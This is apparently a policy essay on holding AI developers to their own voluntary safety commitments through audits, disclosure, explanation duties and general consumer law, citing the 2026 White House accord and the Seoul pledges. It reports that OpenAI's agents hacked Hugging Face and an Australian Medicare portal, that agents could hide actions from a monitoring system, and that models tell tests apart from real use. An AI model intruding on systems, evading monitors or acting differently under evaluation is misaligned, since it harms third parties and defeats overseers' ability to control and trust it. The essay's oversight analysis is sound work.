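# Holding AI developers to their own safety goals without new laws

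## What it means to regulate through a company's own safety goals

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish goals for keeping those models safe. They set some of these goals in their own documents and others in joint pledges to governments, and most are voluntary. If no legislature has passed an AI law that enforces these goals, can public officials still hold developers to them by ensuring that failure is visible and has consequences?

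On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Donald Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short pledge on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord carries no penalty. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The next day the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation in the summer, before the accord was signed (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). The FTC has legal powers that the accord does not provide, and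 holding developers to their own safety goals without new laws depends largely on whether an agency like it can use those powers against a company that breaks its safety commitments.

### Where the goals come from

A stated safety objective is a safety goal or commitment that a developer has declared publicly, either on its own or in a pledge to a government. Developers have declared such objectives in safety frameworks, pledges and founding missions.

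A developer's safety framework sets out which capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. These commitments are typically conditional. For example, if tests suggest that a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the company adds certain safeguards before release. The point at which the condition is met is called a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reports that 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025. It also notes that several developers released models that year with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

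Pledges to governments began in earnest in July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the White House, including on security testing and public reporting. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the announcement contained no enforcement mechanism, and that the commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release.

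The most detailed pledge came from the Seoul summit of May 2024, where 16 companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and two firms from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, reproduced in the document archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. A company that could not keep a risk below its threshold would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies had therefore promised governments that they would make further commitments, which they would write themselves. More companies had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

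The accord of September 2026 is mostly about who checks a company's controls, and it initially set no deadlines. CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) that on 3 December the signatories agreed with officials to hire an external auditor by 31 December, and the White House announced that they would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January 2027.

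Founding missions are much looser. In the UK government's press release on the Seoul summit, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), OpenAI executive Anna Makanju described a goal of this kind, ensuring that AI "is safe and benefits all of humanity". It is hard to imagine a test that would show a company had failed to meet such a goal. A mission matters more where the law gives it weight, as charity law does with a charity's purposes.

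### From a stated goal to changed conduct

Regulating a company through its own safety goals depends on four steps. The company states a goal, someone sees that the company has breached it, someone penalizes the company, and the company changes its conduct, either after the penalty or beforehand because it expects one.

No one can tell whether a company has broken a safety goal unless the goal is clear. A bare promise to develop AI responsibly, for example, gives an assessor nothing to measure. Apparently for this reason, the Seoul commitments say that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

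Even when a company's safety goal is clear, a breach stays private if no outsider can look inside the company. At the time of the Seoul summit, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto observed that the public and government leaders could not see enough to assess the risks of frontier models. In November 2026 the news agency IANS, in *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, relayed a similar complaint that Washington relies on the assurances of the firms that build advanced systems until it can assess those systems itself. Sometimes the developer cannot see the breach either, so it could cross its own threshold in good faith. Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go undetected in testing.

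Developers seem to have faced no consequences for falling short of the Bletchley promise, though it was fairly specific and the press reported the shortfall. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of the four developers had still not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access by late April 2024. When the magazine asked the responsible UK department whether voluntary commitments were enough, it pointed to the newer agreements reached in Seoul, which it said "speak for themselves".

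Even when missing a safety goal has real consequences for a company, it may not change its conduct. It can accept the consequences or rewrite the goal. If its conduct does change, outsiders may struggle to tell why. OpenAI delayed the launch of its newest model over safety concerns in the week of the accord, according to the Associated Press in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Official pressure might explain the delay, but so might the company's own alarm at its agents, which had been breaking into other organisations' systems.

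The expected cost of breaking a promise is the chance that outsiders notice, multiplied by the chance that someone then penalizes the company and by the size of the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking a promise saves a company $500 million, outsiders would notice 30% of the time, someone would then penalize the company half the time, and the penalty would be $2 billion. The expected cost is 0.3 × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $300 million, so the company gains by breaking its promise. Now suppose that an external evaluator, meaning a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safeguards, doubles the chance that a broken promise is noticed. The expected cost rises to $600 million, and keeping the promise becomes worthwhile even though the penalty hasn't changed. This calculation leaves out executives who keep a promise because they believe in it, and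 there may well be some. But it suggests that officials who cannot raise penalties can still strengthen a company's incentive to keep its promises by making violations easier for outsiders to notice.

### Without voters or vetoes

Elected governments also make promises that nobody can enforce in the ordinary way, and they keep a fair number of them. They do so partly because voters punish leaders who break public promises (theorists call this loss an audience cost), and partly because a court, a second chamber or a coalition partner can veto a decision to go back on a commitment.

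An AI developer has no voters who can remove its leaders. Customers, employees and investors can hurt it by leaving, but they are a poor substitute. A customer who leaves over a broken safety promise gives up a useful product, and the people a dangerous model would harm may never have been customers.

Officials also usually cannot block a model's release or the rewriting of a commitment, though general laws such as export controls may sometimes let them stop a release. Under the Seoul text, the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", and the companies then owe the public an update with reasons but need nobody's consent. The board committee in the 2026 accord comes closest to a veto inside the company. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists the committee's duties as overseeing the controls, receiving reports from the internal teams and auditors, and ensuring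 that the company fixes the problems they find. The listed duties do not include the power to stop a release, and the committee's members are the company's own directors.

### Three levels of backing

Companies mostly face no voters or vetoes, so whether they keep a promise depends largely on what else backs it. The weakest backing is publicity alone. Journalists, researchers or officials point out a breach, and the company may lose trust, staff or business as a result. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the Seoul commitments to work this way, by helping the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Officials can also apply informal pressure through requests, criticism and threats made outside any formal rule or order.

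General law, which binds all firms or charities and is not specific to AI, is stronger. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in 2023 that a company that broke its White House commitments might face FTC action under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, because the agency had already treated some broken public promises as violations. Arnold & Porter made the same point about the 2026 accord and added that the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a public company's departure from its commitment amounted to a material misrepresentation. The FTC has since subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, as Engadget reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Neither the subpoenas nor the lawsuits amount to a ruling that a developer must keep its safety promises.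 When the FTC confirmed its investigation, it had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

The strongest level is an AI-specific statute, which places duties on AI developers even if they never promised anything. A company cannot cancel those duties by changing its published policies. "Without statutes" here means only without AI-specific statutes. The FTC Act is a statute, but it counts as general law because it applies to businesses in many industries.

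### Reasons for and against

The most obvious attraction is speed. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in 2023 that binding AI rules would take time to become law, and presented the commitments as some accountability in the meantime. The 2026 accord went from signature to its first deadline for hiring auditors in about three months. On the day of the signing, by contrast, Trump gave an adviser 60 days just to draft a new legal definition of the technology, which Congress would then have to pass. But the 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues, and more than three years later the accord still says that codifying its steps "may make sense" over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the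 matter as more or less settled.

A company can also revise a framework faster than a legislature can amend a law, which matters when the science moves quickly. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Commitments that companies can adjust are one way to act early at lower risk. Hadfield praised the Seoul text for this flexibility, and OpenAI's Makanju welcomed its emphasis on refining approaches as the science advances.

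Because the developer trains the model, sees the early test results and knows which safeguards it can build, a goal it drafts is likely to be technically workable, and officials can borrow from it later. It is also harder for a company to call a standard absurd when it wrote that standard. One worry, which Business Standard raised in *US AI accord*, is that the developer becomes both the maker and the main assessor of its own technology.

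Companies' safety goals are often vague, and a company that writes its own has an incentive to keep them loose. The 2026 accord requires an independent auditor but, as Business Standard noted, doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method. Two signatories could therefore comply by hiring different auditors to run very different tests.

A company can drop a voluntary commitment or decline to renew it. Microsoft and Amazon signed voluntary commitments in 2023 and again at Seoul. In September 2026, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the Seoul commitments but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory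 measures". Companies' freedom to withdraw seems to be the hardest objection to answer from within the approach, because a company is most likely to drop a promise when keeping it has become expensive.

The last objection is that officials who can press a company without a published rule can also press one firm and spare its rival, or use safety as a pretext for something else. By August 2026 the White House had a framework for reviewing frontier models that it kept private, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller labs were unhappy about it. In September a coalition asked the administration to release the framework, arguing in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that public oversight of the government's own review is essential in a democracy. Without seeing the standard, a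 company cannot show that it met it, and the public cannot tell whether officials applied it evenly.

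## Wording a safety goal so that failure can be shown

A safety goal that outsiders can check has six parts. It states who must act, what they must do, how much is enough and by when. It also gives outsiders evidence they can examine and attaches a consequence to failure. A goal with only some of these parts may still be useful, but each missing part makes it easier for a company to deny that it fell short.

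One promise in the Seoul commitments is worded so that failure can be shown. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The actor, the action and the deadline are clear, a company has either published a framework or it hasn't, and the published document is the evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) could therefore name six companies that had committed to publish and had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The promise lacked only a consequence for breaking it.

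The strictest Seoul promise is much harder to check. A company must not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds, but in the copy held by AGORA this applies only "in the extreme". The company sets the thresholds and assesses whether the remaining risk falls below them. It should define them with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". That phrase occurs four times in a short text, and each time the company can decide how far the duty goes. The duty to be open about all this has an exception for sensitive commercial information. Outsiders therefore could not tell from the release of a new model whether the company had kept this promise.

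### Aspirations and if-then commitments

An aspiration sets out what a company will work toward but not how much is enough. In the 2023 White House commitments, for example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. Two people who knew all the facts about a company could still disagree about whether it had kept this commitment.

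In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt, and gave a company one point if its documents showed it had done what the excerpt described, and otherwise none. Although each score was a yes-or-no judgment, the two researchers who separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator initially agreed on only 363 of them, or about 76%. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and to uneven detail in the companies' documents.

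OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Apple, which signed only in July 2024, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights, because the study scores disclosure, and a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document. Just one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its security in detail. Some disclosure does seem possible, since at least one company met each of the indicators on weight security. The scores also show only what outsiders could verify about the first round of pledges some 18 months after it began, so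 they don't cover anything companies have published since.

High scores need the same caution. Companies averaged 92% on the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images, partly because several received credit despite making no audio or image models. Meta earned the child-protection point for partnering with child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the commitments' wording offered no basis for a stricter standard. They recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show completion, fit the companies that sign, and allow public verification, for instance through a report from each company six months later.

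An if-then commitment replaces the general direction with a trigger and a response. Stelling and colleagues describe its structure in terms from risk management. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model may be, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching threshold, and if the company cannot achieve that, it pauses development or deployment. With invented numbers, such a commitment might read as follows:

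> If access to the model raises novices' success rate on a fixed test of weapons-related laboratory skills by more than 10 percentage points, the company will not release the model until outside testers get past its safeguards in fewer than 1% of attempts.

Both halves contain a number, and someone other than the company could measure each.

Few real commitments look like this. OpenAI's framework comes fairly close on the risk side. One of its thresholds for AI that improves itself is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Most companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". On the safeguard side, Stelling and colleagues found no company that had committed to a measurable figure, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Other commitments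 have a trigger but a very weak response. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", so xAI decides both whether the risks meet that description and whether to act.

The study scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, which the researchers adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere was last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

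| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practice of every peer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |

Identifying risks has the lowest median, largely because almost no company commits to look for dangers outside the categories it already tracks. Analysis and evaluation is arguably weaker still, since even the best available wording would score only 39%. This is where a company should define how much risk it will accept, and every company scored below 25% on that question. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But it does not say what probability of such harm it would tolerate, so nobody can tell whether a given release exceeds the limit. Within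 risk treatment, companies scored lowest on measures against losing control of a model, with a median of 6%.

The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. The researchers call it aspirational, and AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop such practices. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third, and Anthropic has since replaced the framework that was scored. The study checks whether a commitment exists, not whether it is a good one, so a company can score well for a clear threshold that it has set far too high. But a typical company could have tripled its score, to 54%, by copying commitments that its competitors had already published, so the immaturity of the science can't fully explain the low scores.

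A company can ignore a clear commitment as easily as a vague one, but the breach is easier to catch. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed in its framework to share its models' test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. People without inside access to xAI could see that the card was missing.

### Goals that force an explanation

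A fixed penalty for every missed goal would be unfair when the organisation was not at fault, and it would encourage organisations to pick easy goals. British monetary policy requires a public explanation instead. The Bank of England targets 2% annual consumer price inflation. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister. The letter must explain why inflation has moved away from the target and what the Bank is doing to bring it back, according to the Bank of England's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (2026).

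The exchange of April 2026 is typical. On 22 April the Office for National Statistics published an inflation rate of 3.3% for March, above the 3% limit. On 30 April the governor wrote to the Chancellor and addressed the required questions one by one, starting with why inflation had moved away from the target (Bank of England, 2026). The Chancellor replied the same day and acknowledged the Bank's forecast that inflation would average 3.1% in the second quarter and return to 3.3% in the third because of energy costs arising from the Iran war (HM Treasury, *CPI inflation*, 2026). Anyone could later check that forecast against the published figures.

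This works without anyone having to accuse the Bank of anything. A statistics office that the Bank does not control publishes the inflation figure, and the governor has no say in whether the Bank has missed its target. After a miss, a named person must answer set questions in a letter, and the recipient replies in public.

The letters do not guarantee that the Bank hits its target. The governor, Andrew Bailey, had already written in September 2025, when inflation was 3.8% (Bailey (2025)), and again that December, when it was 3.2% (Bailey). At three in under eight months, the letters could become routine and have few readers. Still, each one adds to a record of causes and forecasts that critics can use to judge the next.

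Much of this procedure would transfer to AI. A developer could commit that its chief executive will write to a named official within ten days whenever a test result crosses one of its thresholds. The letter would explain what happened and what the company will do, and the company would publish it. The Seoul signatories' duty to explain changes in their approach is weaker, because the text does not require a letter when a model crosses a threshold and names no recipient or deadline.

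The Bank of England's inflation target has a legal basis that an AI company's safety goal would lack. The Bank of England Act 1998 makes price stability the Bank's objective and lets the Treasury define it. The Treasury does so in a formal remit, which also requires the governor to write an open letter when inflation strays too far from the target. The governor cannot change the remit to avoid writing these letters, but an AI company can rewrite its own safety framework.

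AI safety also has no agreed index. Statisticians measure inflation every month by a published method, and few people dispute that a rise from 2% to 4% means prices are growing faster. Researchers have only begun to propose equivalents for AI. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests three, one of which counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make a model misbehave. It multiplies each tester's hours by a weight for independence and another for access, and adds the results. Full access to a model's internals has a weight of 1 and access through the public interface has a weight of 0.2, so 1,000 hours of fully independent testing through the public interface count as 200. Mehta calls these access weights "illustrative placeholders". The measure would be useful for showing how hard people had looked for problems, but Mehta points out that a heavily tested model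 is not always safer.

Another difference is that the Bank can miss its target by a point, explain itself and correct course over the following year. Some of the harms that safety frameworks address would be irreversible, so a letter afterwards would be of little use. A letter would have to be triggered earlier, by a test result or a failed safeguard, and such signals predict harm much less reliably than a price index measures inflation.

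British company law offers a model that needs no index. Under "comply or explain", many companies listed in London must report whether they follow each provision of the UK Corporate Governance Code, such as having different people as chair and chief executive, and give reasons for every departure. AI developers could do the same with a common list of safety practices. The best practices that Stelling and colleagues found across the 12 frameworks would be a reasonable first draft.

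*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) covers 245 non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. Compliance with the code rose over the period, but companies that departed from it often gave investors standard explanations with little information in them. This suggests that a duty to explain needs someone who can reject a poor explanation. Shareholders can at least vote against directors who offer one. A similar duty for AI safety goals would probably have to fix the questions in advance, as the Bank's letters do, and name someone to judge the answers.

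### Rewriting the accord's auditor clause

The White House accord of September 2026, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", shows how much a short promise can leave open. Its text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits".

- The company runs "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
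- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring observed in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the accord purports to represent all companies "training and deploying frontier models", although only six signed it.

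The promise about hacking is the easiest of these to check from outside, because the owner of a system that a model has broken into may notice and report it. Almost everything else happens inside the company, and the text doesn't say how to measure whether a control is "robust". Outsiders therefore depend heavily on the external auditor. Under the third layer, each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether its controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This wording leaves at least five questions open.

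The company chooses the auditor, and the accord does not define independence, so it gives no way to settle a dispute over whether an auditor is independent. *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that Anthropic has announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in AI evaluation and oversight. Evaluators would work inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees. This could make them very good at finding problems, but people may reasonably disagree about whether a partner in a joint investment is independent.

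A developer could meet this clause by hiring an auditor without ever completing an audit, because the clause sets no date for a first assessment, no frequency and no link to a model's release.

**Access.** An auditor who reads the company's documents and one who attacks the model directly could both satisfy the clause. According to dpa-AFX, the field has no established standards for evaluators' access, reporting or funding.

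The auditor reports to the board committee, and the company doesn't have to show the findings to anyone else. Companies' own frameworks don't make up for this, since all 12 that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

The board committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems, but the company has no deadline and may release the model in the meantime.

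The words "as intended" are also a problem because the company decides what it intends, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control was working as intended. Anthropic's earlier framework had a similar limit, since it provided for roughly annual outside reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor needs a published standard to measure the controls against.

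The clause could instead consist of five questions, each with a yes-or-no answer. The dates and time limits in them are illustrative.

| Left open | Yes-or-no test |
|---|---|
| Who | By 31 December 2026, has the company published the name of an auditor that has no other commercial ties to it? |
| When | Did the auditor finish assessing each new frontier model, against a published standard, before the company released it? |
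| Access | Has the auditor confirmed publicly that it received everything on a published list, including test logs, interviews with staff and a version of the model without safeguards? |
| Publication | Did the auditor publish its findings in its own words within 30 days, marking anything that it withheld for security reasons? |
| Remedy | For every serious problem, did the auditor confirm a fix within 60 days, or did the company take the model out of use until it could? |

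An outsider could apply all five tests using public documents, provided the auditor reports honestly. Drafters could reasonably choose other terms. For example, Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture might well fail the first test, even if the evaluators were excellent. A drafter who values the evaluators' inside access more than strict independence might only ask the company to disclose its ties to the auditor. That test would be easier to pass but would still have a definite answer.

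Companies would probably resist wording this exact, because the second test could delay a release and a precise promise is easier to use against them in court. A company could also pass all five tests with an incompetent auditor, since the tests show that an audit took place, not that the model is safe. According to Crowell & Moring, California adopted laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, and this may help with competence.

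The rewritten clause would still carry no penalty, because none of the five tests includes one. But if the answer to one of them were "no", a journalist could report it, or a regulator could compare it with the company's public claims, without first arguing about what the company had promised.

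## How breaches and changed promises come to light

A clearly worded promise is of little use to outsiders until one of them has evidence that the company broke it. That evidence can come from six sources, and the company controls access to most of them.

| Source | What it can see | Who controls access | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own reports | Test results, incidents and internal decisions | The company | Whatever the company has not noticed or prefers to leave out |
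| Victims | Damage to their own systems | Nobody | Who caused the damage, and any breach that stays inside the developer |
| Staff | Decisions and discussions that no report records | The company, through confidentiality rules and the power to dismiss | Other teams' work |
| Independent monitors | Published documents and released products | Nobody, as long as the material is public | Unpublished tests and models in internal use |
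| External evaluators | Whatever their agreement covers | The company, by contract | Anything outside the agreed scope or dates |
| Government testers | Models that developers submit | The company, where testing is voluntary | Models that developers withhold, and dangers that the tests fail to bring out |

### Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, while trying to solve the tasks in an evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents compromised parts of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the breach, announcing on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had informed law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind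 breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI did not know either. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company contacted Hugging Face that same day to ask about the attack. On 19 July it noticed suspicious activity on its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found while investigating, learned that they no longer worked, and realised that both companies were looking into the same incident. It told the public on 21 July.

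OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly only two days after its first suspicions, but the attack had ended six days before OpenAI noticed anything. A company can report only what its monitoring detects. Hugging Face had also already told the public and law enforcement, so staying quiet would have been a serious risk for OpenAI.

OpenAI itself disclosed the Australian breach. It learned in August that its agents had gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reported this on 10 September, at least ten days and possibly more than five weeks later. A parliamentary hearing followed in October. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* counts the hacking of an Australian government website among a wave of admissions that followed the Hugging Face breach.

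Two cases can't establish a rule, and OpenAI may have needed the time to work out what its agents had reached. Still, Hugging Face's announcement largely determined the timing of disclosure in July, whereas OpenAI chose the timing in the Australian case. There may also be incidents that no victim has noticed. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If that allegation is right, outsiders had probably heard of only a small share of those incidents.

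Even after the Hugging Face breach was public, the details came slowly. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions at a round table on 23 July because the company was still investigating. OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on 26 August. On the same day METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI first noticed the suspicious activity on 19 July, so they were not asked to examine why OpenAI took so long to notice it.

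### Staff and independent monitors

Employees can learn of a breach before anyone writes it down, and some companies let them report it internally. Anthropic, for example, has an anonymous channel for staff to flag possible violations of its safety framework, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These reports go to the company, so outsiders learn of a problem only if the company or an employee tells them.

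Employees who talk to outside evaluators may lose their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Outsiders can't easily tell whose account is right, but employees who believe Balesni's will probably tell evaluators less, even if it is wrong.

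Independent monitors work from public material, so they need no one's permission. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs Watchtower, a site that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher describes several of its cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In one, xAI published a framework in August 2025 that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Because the rule set a numerical limit, an outsider could compare that limit with the published score, and xAI had to argue about the rule's scope.

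Monitors find it harder to show a breach when it depends on whether a company ran a test. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson first said that the earlier model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. The Midas Project could show that performance had jumped, but could not check Google's account of the tests.

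A monitor also can't settle what a promise means. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project says this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only if the model could also act on its own over long periods. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a release. The Midas Project criticizes these companies, so its reading of a disputed clause isn't a neutral ruling. The group's strongest cases are those, like xAI's, in which readers can check both the promise and the result.

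### Evaluators inside the company

External evaluators can examine evidence that monitors never see, and some publish unwelcome findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had based that conclusion on the claim that its models could not easily replace entry-level researchers. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's older tests had become too easy to settle this, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR criticized the argument but did not find that the risk was high. Anthropic continued to submit to such reviews, and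 in October and November METR published two more, of sections in the company's August risk report.

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators much closer access. Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators in the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September.

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't seem to meet that standard.

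Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which followed in October, comes closer to the original promise. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has waived its right to block them. So far METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Others, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A security consultant pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot read everything a large developer produces.

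OpenAI had tried a small version of embedding before Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The public got a broad summary rather than the 61-page report OpenAI received.

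On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms. They differ considerably from what Anthropic agreed with METR, especially in how long evaluators stay and what they may publish.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | One researcher each, with internal code, documentation and some technical staff | A broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
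| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six researchers, with access close to an employee's | METR's own assessments. Anthropic can request removals only in narrow categories, and METR can describe and dispute them |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports. OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
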